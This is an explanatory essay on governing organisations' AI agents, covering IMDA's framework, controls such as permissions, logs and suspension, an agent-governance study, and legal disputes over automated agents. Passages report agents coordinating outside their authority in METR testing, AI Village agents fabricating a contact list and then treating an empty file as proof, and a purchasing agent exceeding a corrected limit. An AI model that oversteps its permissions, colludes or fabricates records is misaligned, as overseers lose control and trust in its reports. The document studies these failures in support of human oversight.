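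A repairer unknown to the insurer might have a hundred excellent reviews, all from agents with the same owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, but one person can run many agents without meaning to deceive anyone. Either way, the number of agents giving good reviews is weak evidence of how many people were satisfied.

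For these reasons, the researchers recommend treating any unknown agent as a possible adversary, however helpful it seems. An organisation can limit its agents to a few harmless actions, or give them more freedom but have them deal with other agents through shared infrastructure that supports voluntary standards. That infrastructure is still largely immature, so the insurer would do better to accept documents from unknown agents and leave any negotiation with them to staff.

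The insurer may already be in this position without knowing it. If a customer uses an AI browser to fill in the insurer's online claim form, an agent that the insurer does not govern has joined the system. The insurer may have tested its own agents only on claims that people typed.

### Singapore's framework

The three tiers show who can act on a risk, but an insurer also has to decide which tasks to give its agents and how much freedom to allow them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more useful for that decision. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026. Its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Version 1.5, dated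 20 May, takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA divides the work into four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing users to act responsibly. Its risk assessment separates how much harm a mistake would do from how likely a mistake is. Harm depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions can be undone. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to outside systems.

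The framework also separates an agent's *action-space*, the range of things it can do, from its *autonomy*, the extent to which it decides how to do them. An agent that can only read files but decides for itself how to investigate a fault has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. This distinction partly answers Castelfranchi's objection to treating autonomy as a single quantity.

Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, supplied a worked example. It scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse the action, and whether a person could realistically review it.

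| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting codes | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos says replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. It was testing its own product and gives no error rates, so the case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that the method prevents mistakes.

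The two frameworks overlap less than their subjects suggest. IMDA covers single agents, groups of agents and staff training, but says little about what to do when an organisation cannot inspect the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues concentrate on that problem, and offer a selection of controls without prescribing any. IMDA cites an earlier Gradient Institute report on groups of agents, and Reid and colleagues list the first version of IMDA's framework among their recommended guides to single agents. The insurer could use the Singaporean framework to decide that a $20,000 repair needs approval, and the Australian one to find out whether it can enforce that decision on a shared platform.

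### The basic measures in working detail

An inventory of agents comes first, because a company cannot govern an agent it does not know about. IMDA warns of *agent sprawl*, in which agents multiply without central management until nobody is sure where some of them came from and older ones cannot work properly with newer ones. An entry for the insurer's assessment agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
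|---|---|
| Identity | Motor assessment agent, instance 7 |
| Owner | Head of motor claims |
| May read | Claims assigned to it and the related policies |
| May do | Approve repairs up to $5,000 |
| Must refer to a person | Larger repairs, refusals and suspected fraud |
| May delegate | Requests for quotes, to sub-agents that cannot approve anything |
| Log | Every action, message and approval |
| Suspension | Expires after 30 days unless renewed; the owner or duty manager can stop it at once |

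**Named owner.** The owner is responsible for the agent's configuration and behaviour. With an owner named in advance, the insurer does not have to find a single decisive mistake before someone takes charge of fixing the problem. Whether the insurer must compensate a customer is a separate legal question.

**Verifiable identity.** A company may run many copies of the same agent, so each copy needs its own lasting identifier. Reid and colleagues advise giving agents their own credentials and managing them in the same system as staff accounts. If the assessment agent used its owner's login, the records would attribute its repair approvals to the head of motor claims.

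When an agent deals with another organisation, that organisation must be able to verify whom the agent represents. Payment companies can already do this within their own networks. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an agent to buy things through Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. The open internet has suitable technical standards but no widely trusted body to issue the credentials. Websites faced a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. Agent credentials are also hard to withdraw, because nobody stays in contact with everyone who might rely on them.

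**Limited permissions and delegated authority.** An agent should have only the permissions its job requires, and it should pass on fewer still. If A is the set of actions open to an agent and T is the set that a delegated task requires, the sub-agent should receive at most

A ∩ T,

the actions that belong to both sets. The assessment agent can approve repairs, but requesting a quote does not require that power, so the sub-agent does not get it. Nor can the sub-agent gain a power that the assessment agent lacks.

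The company also has to check authority when the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Within one company, the principal might cancel the order, but here the supplier has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

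**Approval points.** Electric Elves calculated when asking a person was worth the delay, but an organisation also has to consider how many requests its staff can review properly. With the most effective approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' test, the median decision took 33 seconds. At that rate, one reviewer working seven hours without a pause could handle about 760 requests. If the insurer's agents took 6,000 actions a day, it would need eight reviewers to approve every action, but only three if 30 per cent of actions needed approval.

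Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known mistakes in the review queue. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted mistakes when they have plenty of time but 11 during a normal shift, the insurer can roughly estimate how many more mistakes they miss because of the workload. Keeping some decisions entirely for people helps them maintain the skills they need for reviewing.

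**Logs.** A useful log records what each agent received, inferred, did and passed on. In the example of the missing accident date, a list of messages would show that the date was absent, but only a record of inferences would show that the assessment agent had filled it in. On a shared platform, each company keeps and signs its own part of the record, and common identifiers let investigators join the parts. Signing commits a repairer to its account of events, but the signature does not prove that the repairer fitted the bumper.

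**Suspension.** Someone must have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and cancel any actions that have not yet taken effect. Stopping the assessment agent should also stop its sub-agents, which might otherwise keep requesting quotes unsupervised. Time limits and caps on the number of running agents help contain the sub-agents if the stop signal fails to reach them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents under test coordinated with one another outside their authority. A company that could stop agents only one at a time would struggle to respond to an incident of that size.

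### Evidence on whether the measures work

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether a written governance procedure makes agents better at their work. They distilled a procedure of about 5,200 characters from their own framework for organisations of agents and added it to the agents' instructions, changing nothing else about the agents.

The test used 75 tasks in a simulated healthcare system with 20 applications. Equal numbers of tasks covered requesting an insurer's approval before treatment (prior authorisation), reviewing for the insurer whether care is appropriate (utilisation management), and coordinating patients' care (care management). A task counted as a success only if the records in the system met every requirement afterwards. Agents could also earn a partial score between 0 and 1.

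The full procedure did not reliably help less capable models. In one comparison it lowered the average partial score from 0.431 to 0.393. A single sentence telling the agent to reread whatever it had written to the system, to confirm that the change had been saved, raised the score to 0.590 and complete successes from 2 of 20 to 4 of 20. Johnson and Naimi conclude that a long procedure helps only a model with spare capacity.

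The results for stronger models were mixed. With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 of 25 prior-authorisation tasks (40 per cent) instead of 6 (24 per cent). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 12 to 32 per cent. But the effect was close to zero on some other leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini's partial score for utilisation management fell by 0.248.

Johnson and Naimi then gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished job required in each case, based on the relevant policy and published standards but not on the hidden answers. It completed 68 per cent of prior-authorisation tasks on a single attempt. The study also reports a figure of 84 per cent, which comes from selecting among five attempts. With the description, the model completed about 39 per cent of utilisation-management tasks, compared with 16 per cent under the general procedure. But in care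 management it completed 40 per cent, compared with 56 per cent under the general procedure.

The samples are small. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 2 and 4 successes in 20 about two-thirds of the time. The improvement in prior authorisation is more credible because it appeared in models from three companies. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory.

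The study also tested only instructions and measured only whether the agent completed its task. It gives good reason to be sceptical of long rulebooks in an agent's prompt, but provides almost no evidence about spending limits, credentials or suspension. These controls are meant to contain the damage when an agent gets a task wrong or ignores its instructions.

Other research supports this distinction. Mireshghallah and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that language models summarising meetings disclosed private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions on privacy. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may forget or bypass a rule in its prompt. Hossain and colleagues' test showed that human approval is not fully reliable either.

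Using a second model as a checker gives less protection than it might seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Mixing models from different companies did not prevent a long failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat room. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have helped more than another model's opinion.

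Evidence from ordinary workplaces is scarce. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mostly record failures that are already known outside the company, and companies are reluctant to report the subtler ones they discover internally because they worry about their reputations. A company that adopts these measures therefore relies mainly on experience with human staff and conventional software. That experience is a reasonable basis for access limits and audit trails, but a weaker one for supervising large numbers of agents that work faster than people can read.

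### What rules and approvals cost

Companies use agents because agents work quickly and choose how to do a task, but controls reduce both advantages. The insurer's agent cannot settle a claim in seconds if it has to wait for a person, and it cannot improve on a fixed procedure that it has to follow. Reid and colleagues accept this trade-off. They also describe a problem with conventional risk assessment, which requires a company to list a system's activities before approving it. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, so many projects never get past the trial stage, and others go ahead only after the company has restricted the agent to routine work.

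The best reply is that the measures differ greatly in how much autonomy they remove. Giving an agent an identity, a log and a named owner hardly restricts what it can do. A spending limit still lets it act freely below that amount. Approvals take the most time, so a company should save them for actions that are serious or hard to undo, as Dayos did. Controls can also make more autonomy acceptable. An insurer that can trace and stop its assessment agent can more easily justify letting it approve $5,000 repairs alone than an insurer that would discover a mistake only in its annual accounts.

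Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to extend this to agents with broader jobs. A company could approve an agent's plan for each piece of work instead of approving the agent for everything it might do. Or it could treat the agent somewhat like an apprentice and widen its permissions as evidence of good work accumulates. The comparison has limits, because an agent cannot be answerable for its actions as an apprentice can, and its good record may not predict how well it will work after the company replaces its underlying model.

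This reply works best inside one organisation, where the people burdened by a control can also relax it when it proves unnecessary. It is less convincing for agents that deal with outsiders. The insurer cannot build a useful record on counterparties that change their names, and a repair that has begun is hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether flexible, highly autonomous agents have any viable use in dealing with outsiders.

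## Three legal disputes over what automated agents did

If an insurer's agent approves a repair that the policy does not cover, good records can show which agent did it, but not whether the approval binds the insurer or who bears the loss. To settle those questions, a court has to decide whose act the approval was. In 2017 trading programs in Singapore made sales at about 250 times the market price, and the courts had to decide whether those sales were binding. In 2022 an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice, and the airline denied responsibility for it. In 2025 Amazon sued the maker of a shopping agent, and the judges had to decide who was using Amazon's website when the agent shopped there for a customer.

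### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty, so a seller can sue an estate agent who secretly takes a commission from the buyer. Software cannot agree to anything, own anything or be a defendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that American judges often follow, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

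When an employee agrees to a price above their limit, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay by showing that the supplier had no reason to think the employee was authorised to agree to it. A software tool has no authority of its own to exceed, so a company may find it harder to disown a deal the tool made.

Treating programs as tools also makes it unclear how they can form contracts, which require two parties to agree. If a purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's sales agent without human involvement, no person has agreed to the order. Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that it will complete an order.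 An electronic agent is any automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without human review, so the term covers simple ordering scripts as well as language-model agents.

Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Under another section, a person who types 100 instead of 10 may cancel if the seller's program gave them no chance to correct the slip, provided they report it promptly and have not benefited from the goods. When one program makes an error dealing with another, the parties usually have to rely on the general law of mistake. The Singapore courts had to apply their version of that law to a dealing between two programs.

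### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, placing orders so that other traders always had someone to deal with. Its program set its prices by copying them from other exchanges. B2C2, a rival market-maker, used a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. Boonen's program calculated its prices from the other orders on the exchange. He gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders.

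On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its pricing program, which lost its connection to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The remaining orders ran down over six days. From a nearly empty market, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

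Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was never part of the contract. Quoine also argued that its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about.

The Court of Appeal rejected that defence by four to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon (2020), writing for the majority in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, explained that the programs had formed valid contracts, although nobody knew beforehand that they would trade or at what price. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a basic term makes a contract void if the other side knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also acted unconscionably. However, nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

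The majority therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, had known. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had written. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The relevant period ran from the programming to the trade, so an owner who discovered a fault and left the program running to profit from it could not rely on having been unaware of the fault earlier.

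Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its program running, thought a sale at that price unlikely, and learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority added that the customers were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, but not about the terms. The exchange had ordered ether for them at the best available price, and that is what they got.

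Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen himself emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance considered it unjust for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it recognised at once as the result of an error, when Quoine could still reverse the trades without harming anyone else. He objected that the majority's test depended on what Boonen could foresee when he wrote the program, and left out the market conditions that made the error obvious.

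The majority had rejected a similar test that Quoine proposed, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not negotiated a right to review the results. The majority's approach gives more certainty in a market where a buyer may resell within seconds, but Mance's gives a fairer result in this case. He would also have protected innocent third parties who had already bought the bitcoin.

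The majority's rule is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which can respond differently to the same input and which nobody programmed to offer a particular price. Its developers knew nothing about the deal, and the company using it may have written only a few lines of instructions. But under Menon's account, the knowledge of the person running the program also counts, so a court could ask what the deploying organisation knew when it wrote the instructions and while the agent was working. A seller that told its agent to look for buyers with faulty price data would be in a much weaker position than B2C2.

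### Moffatt v Air Canada: answering for a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading.

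Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

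The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. A customer must show that the business owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them wrong information, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada replied that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tickets would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fares, so he awarded the difference from what Moffatt had paid, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

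The chatbot was barely an agent by the standard definition. Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how it worked, but nothing in the decision suggests that it could issue a refund or do anything except answer questions. This did not matter to the claim, which rested on the airline's duty to its customer. A careless statement on an ordinary web page would have breached the same duty.

The decision carries little authority because the Civil Resolution Tribunal does not treat its own earlier decisions as binding. The legal scholar Steve Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

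It also leaves open whether a company is liable when it has tested its chatbot carefully and the chatbot still gives a made-up answer. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, and Air Canada offered almost no evidence of the care it had taken. A customer might avoid the question of care by arguing that the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract, since a business that breaks a contract is normally liable however careful it was.

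### Amazon v. Perplexity: permission from the user and from the site

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, and the Assistant then carries them out on the user's computer.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. It then complained that Comet did not identify itself when the Assistant was active. That identification would have let Amazon block it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, Perplexity maintained that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against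 hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case, barring Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Power had broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The appeal court suspended Chesney's order while it considered the case.

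On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, lifted the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeal court to rule on how the hacking law applies to such agents. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, that the law applies to persons, and that the Assistant is a tool. He concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Because the law is mainly criminal, the judges resolved any doubt against liability. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity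 to break in.

A user can decide what an agent may do for them, such as use their account and spend up to $50, but Amazon decides who may use Amazon's computers. Chesney held that the user's permission does not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that point, because Perplexity needed no authorisation if it never accessed the computers.

Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A user whose agent breaks those terms might lose their account, even though nobody has hacked anything. The same probably applies when a company's purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's portal. The company is the user, so it should read the portal's terms before sending an agent.

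The case continues. Smith limited the decision to the evidence before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeal court. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

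In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, the trial judge narrowed the amended suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contacted the store directly when the Assistant ran on those devices, it would remove one of the main grounds for the August decision.

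### How developers and deploying organisations share the risk

Moffatt could claim from Air Canada regardless of what the airline had agreed with its software suppliers. Such an agreement matters later, when the deploying organisation tries to recover its loss from the developer.

Suppose an airline rents a booking agent for $2,000 a month, and the agent wrongly promises refunds that cost $100,000. Business software contracts commonly limit the developer's liability to a year's fees, here $24,000. The airline would bear at least $76,000, even if the developer was at fault. It might bear the full $100,000, because developers often require customers to check the agent's output.

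A sensible contract puts each risk on the party that can control it. The table shows one way to do this.

| Cause of the loss | Who can best control it | Useful contract term |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores a correct refund rule | Developer | A promise that the agent passes agreed tests, and notice before the model changes |
| The airline gives the agent an outdated rule | Airline | The airline answers for its own instructions and data |
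| The agent pays out more than its limit | Developer if the limit failed; airline if it set the wrong one | A written list of permissions and of who maintains them |
| Nobody can tell what went wrong | Whoever holds the logs | A right to see the logs after an incident |

A small customer may have to accept the developer's standard terms, while a large one can negotiate a higher limit or require the developer to carry insurance. Either way, a company must be able to prove that its terms apply. Quoine could not rely on a clause that it had only posted on its website. Air Canada cited its conditions of carriage but did not give the tribunal a copy, so this defence also failed.

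### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives deploying organisations, which it calls deployers, some duties that they cannot remove by contract with a developer. Most of these apply only to high-risk systems. Examples are systems for recruiting and managing workers, judging whether people are creditworthy, and pricing life or health insurance. The deployer of such a system must:

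- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform workers before using the system at work, and inform people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

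Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act's original bans, such as those on certain manipulative systems, have applied since February 2025.

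Many office agents are not high-risk under the Act. A motor insurer's claims agent probably isn't, because the insurance entry covers only life and health. An agent that hires staff, as Luna did, would be high-risk if a European shop used it. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job its provider never intended can also take on the provider's heavier duties. The Act does not give someone who has lost money a right to compensation, although a breach might support a claim under national law.

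### Whether existing law is enough

One argument for relying on existing law is that it has been enough for judges so far. Menon's majority thought the law of mistake could adapt in small steps and left larger changes to legislators. Rivers applied only ordinary negligence law. Treating software as a tool also gives companies a reason to supervise it. If an agent were a legal person, a company could leave its debts with an agent that had no money.

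Liability is harder to assign when a loss has several causes. Suppose a haulier's agent estimates a delivery date but omits the margin of error. A supplier's agent passes the date on as firm, and a manufacturer's agent then cancels a backup order to save money. The part arrives four days late and the factory loses £90,000.

The manufacturer has a contract only with the supplier, which has limited its liability to £10,000. The manufacturer could try suing the haulier or the agents' developers for negligence, but English courts, for example, rarely award damages for purely financial loss between businesses with no contract or similar relationship. Each agent's action may also have been reasonable given the information it had. The manufacturer would probably bear a loss of at least £80,000.

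Defenders of existing law can reply that this is not necessarily a gap, because the manufacturer accepted the limit and its own agent cancelled the backup. When several careless parties cause the same damage, courts in many countries already let the victim recover the full amount from any one of them, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves.

That reply works only if someone can prove who was careless. The evidence is spread across several companies' files, and even complete records of delegated authority cannot show carelessness if no one was careless. The European Commission proposed easing the burden of proof for people harmed by AI, then withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, so the manufacturer could not use them.

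The gap is clearest when pricing agents settle on high prices without communicating, as the repairers' agents might. US and EU rules against price-fixing generally apply only when there is some agreement or concerted conduct between firms. Each repairer may therefore have done nothing unlawful, in which case better evidence would not help the customers. Legislators could require firms to test what their pricing agents learn to do.
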